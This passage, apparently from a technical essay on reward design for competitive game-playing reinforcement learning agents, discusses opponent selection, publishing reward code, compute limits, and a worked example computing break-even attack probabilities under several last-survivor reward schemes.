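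The choice of training opponents matters too. Bansal and colleagues trained sumo wrestlers in four ways and matched them against one another. Humanoids that had trained against only the newest version of their opponent won 25% of their games, while those that had faced versions from the more recent half of training won 63%. Four-legged robots did best when they had faced versions from the whole of training, winning 50% of their games, compared with 34% for those that had faced only the newest version. A developer therefore can't assume that the mixture of opponents that worked in one game will suit another.

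For language models, *MINDGAMES* provides a frozen set of highly ranked agents that made few errors, with a fixed schedule of games, so developers can test new agents offline. However, once a set is public, developers can also train against it. Training a new opponent to beat the finished agent, as Li and colleagues did in FightLadder, is a harder test, but it requires another training run.

These tests measure recklessness directly only if the developer also records attacks. If an agent's attacks succeed much less often against unfamiliar opponents but it keeps attacking just as often, it has misjudged its chances.

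### Publish the rule as the program applies it

Knox and colleagues studied ten driving papers in detail, and only one fully described its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. For the other nine, they had to write to the researchers for the missing details. They suspect that papers with missing details also tend to have worse rewards, but they did not test this.

Such details can change how much risk an agent takes. For example, OpenAI Five's discount horizon affected how much a distant win counted relative to an early kill. The program may also differ from the rule its designer intended, as in the first version of Territory Paint Wars, which chose the winner incorrectly. Publishing the code, with totals worked out for a few matches, would let others find such errors. It would also help entrants look for loopholes, but organisers could ask them to report any before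 the contest.

A full account of a reward would include how the designer arrived at it. Knox and colleagues warn that a reward tuned by trial and error may suit only the learning method and training time used in the tuning. Yet Sony AI found a successful set of penalties largely by trial and error, with test drivers and stewards judging the results. This is partly compatible with the warning, because Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when designers learn something about what they want by watching an agent.

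### When there is too little computing for a win-only reward

A win-only reward avoids most of these problems, but it can require far more training. In a last-survivor game with 20 equally good players, each wins 5% of matches. If one policy wins 5% of the time and another 6%, a developer would need about 8,100 matches with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

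Phasing out added rewards also requires enough computation to complete the schedule. Bansal and colleagues collected 409,600 steps of play in each round, so their phase-out lasted about 205 million steps, or 410 million for penalty kicks. A developer limited to 200 million steps would have to shorten the schedule, or training would end before the added rewards were fully phased out.

On a small budget, potential-based rewards are the best supported option, since they gave the Generals.io agents a clear lead after one day of training and a smaller one after two. Another option is to start some games close to the end, which produces more wins and losses to learn from without changing what earns points. A permanent reward for kills is the hardest to defend, and a designer should calculate the break-even probability before using one.

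### Redesigning a last-survivor reward

Suppose a last-survivor game gives 1 point for each kill, 3 for winning and nothing for dying. An agent that kills five opponents and then dies earns 5 points, while one that wins with a single kill earns 4, so the reward fails the check on preferences.

A match with three players left illustrates the risk. If the agent hides, the other two fight, and the agent then wins a duel with the survivor 40% of the time. If it attacks one of them now, it succeeds with probability q. After a successful attack, it takes the victim's equipment and wins the final duel 60% of the time. If the attack fails, the agent dies. An agent rewarded only for winning should attack when q is above 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67.

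Winning the final duel earns 4 points, 1 for the kill and 3 for the match. Hiding has an expected score of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points. Attacking has an expected score of q × (1 + 0.6 × 4) = 3.4q, where q is the probability that the attack succeeds. The two are equal when q is 1.6 / 3.4, or about 0.47. An attack that works 55% of the time raises the agent's expected score from 1.6 to 1.87 but lowers its chance of winning the match from 40% to 33%.

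| Reward | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Original: 1 per kill, 3 for winning | 0.47 |
| The same, with −3 for dying | 0.54 |
| 1 per kill, 20 for winning | 0.62 |
| Phase-out, at the start (kills only) | 0.25 |
| Phase-out, halfway | 0.47 |
| Phase-out, 90% complete | 0.63 |
| Winning only | 0.67 |
| Winning, plus a potential based on the number of survivors | 0.67 |

The penalty for dying achieves little because an agent that hides and then loses the duel also dies. Raising the reward for winning to 20 is simple and removes most of the error. The phase-out uses Bansal and colleagues' formula, with kills as the added reward and a starting weight of 1. The phase-out ends at the right value, but the agent first learns to attack at very poor odds and has to unlearn this later.

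The last version gives 1 point for winning and adds a potential of 1/n, where n is the number of players still alive. The potential becomes zero when the agent dies or the match ends. A successful attack raises it from 1/3 to 1/2, and a failed one lowers it to zero. From this position, every win earns a total of 2/3 and every loss −1/3, however many kills the agent makes, so the break-even probability returns to 0.67.

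This potential could make an agent too cautious early in training. If the agent hides and one of the others dies, its potential also rises to 1/2, without the immediate risk of attacking. The agent has to learn from experience that it wins fewer duels after hiding. A potential that took equipment into account would help it learn this sooner.

No version of the reward corrects an agent's mistaken estimate of q, which may be why the 2025 Generals.io agent attacked too often even though only winning counted.
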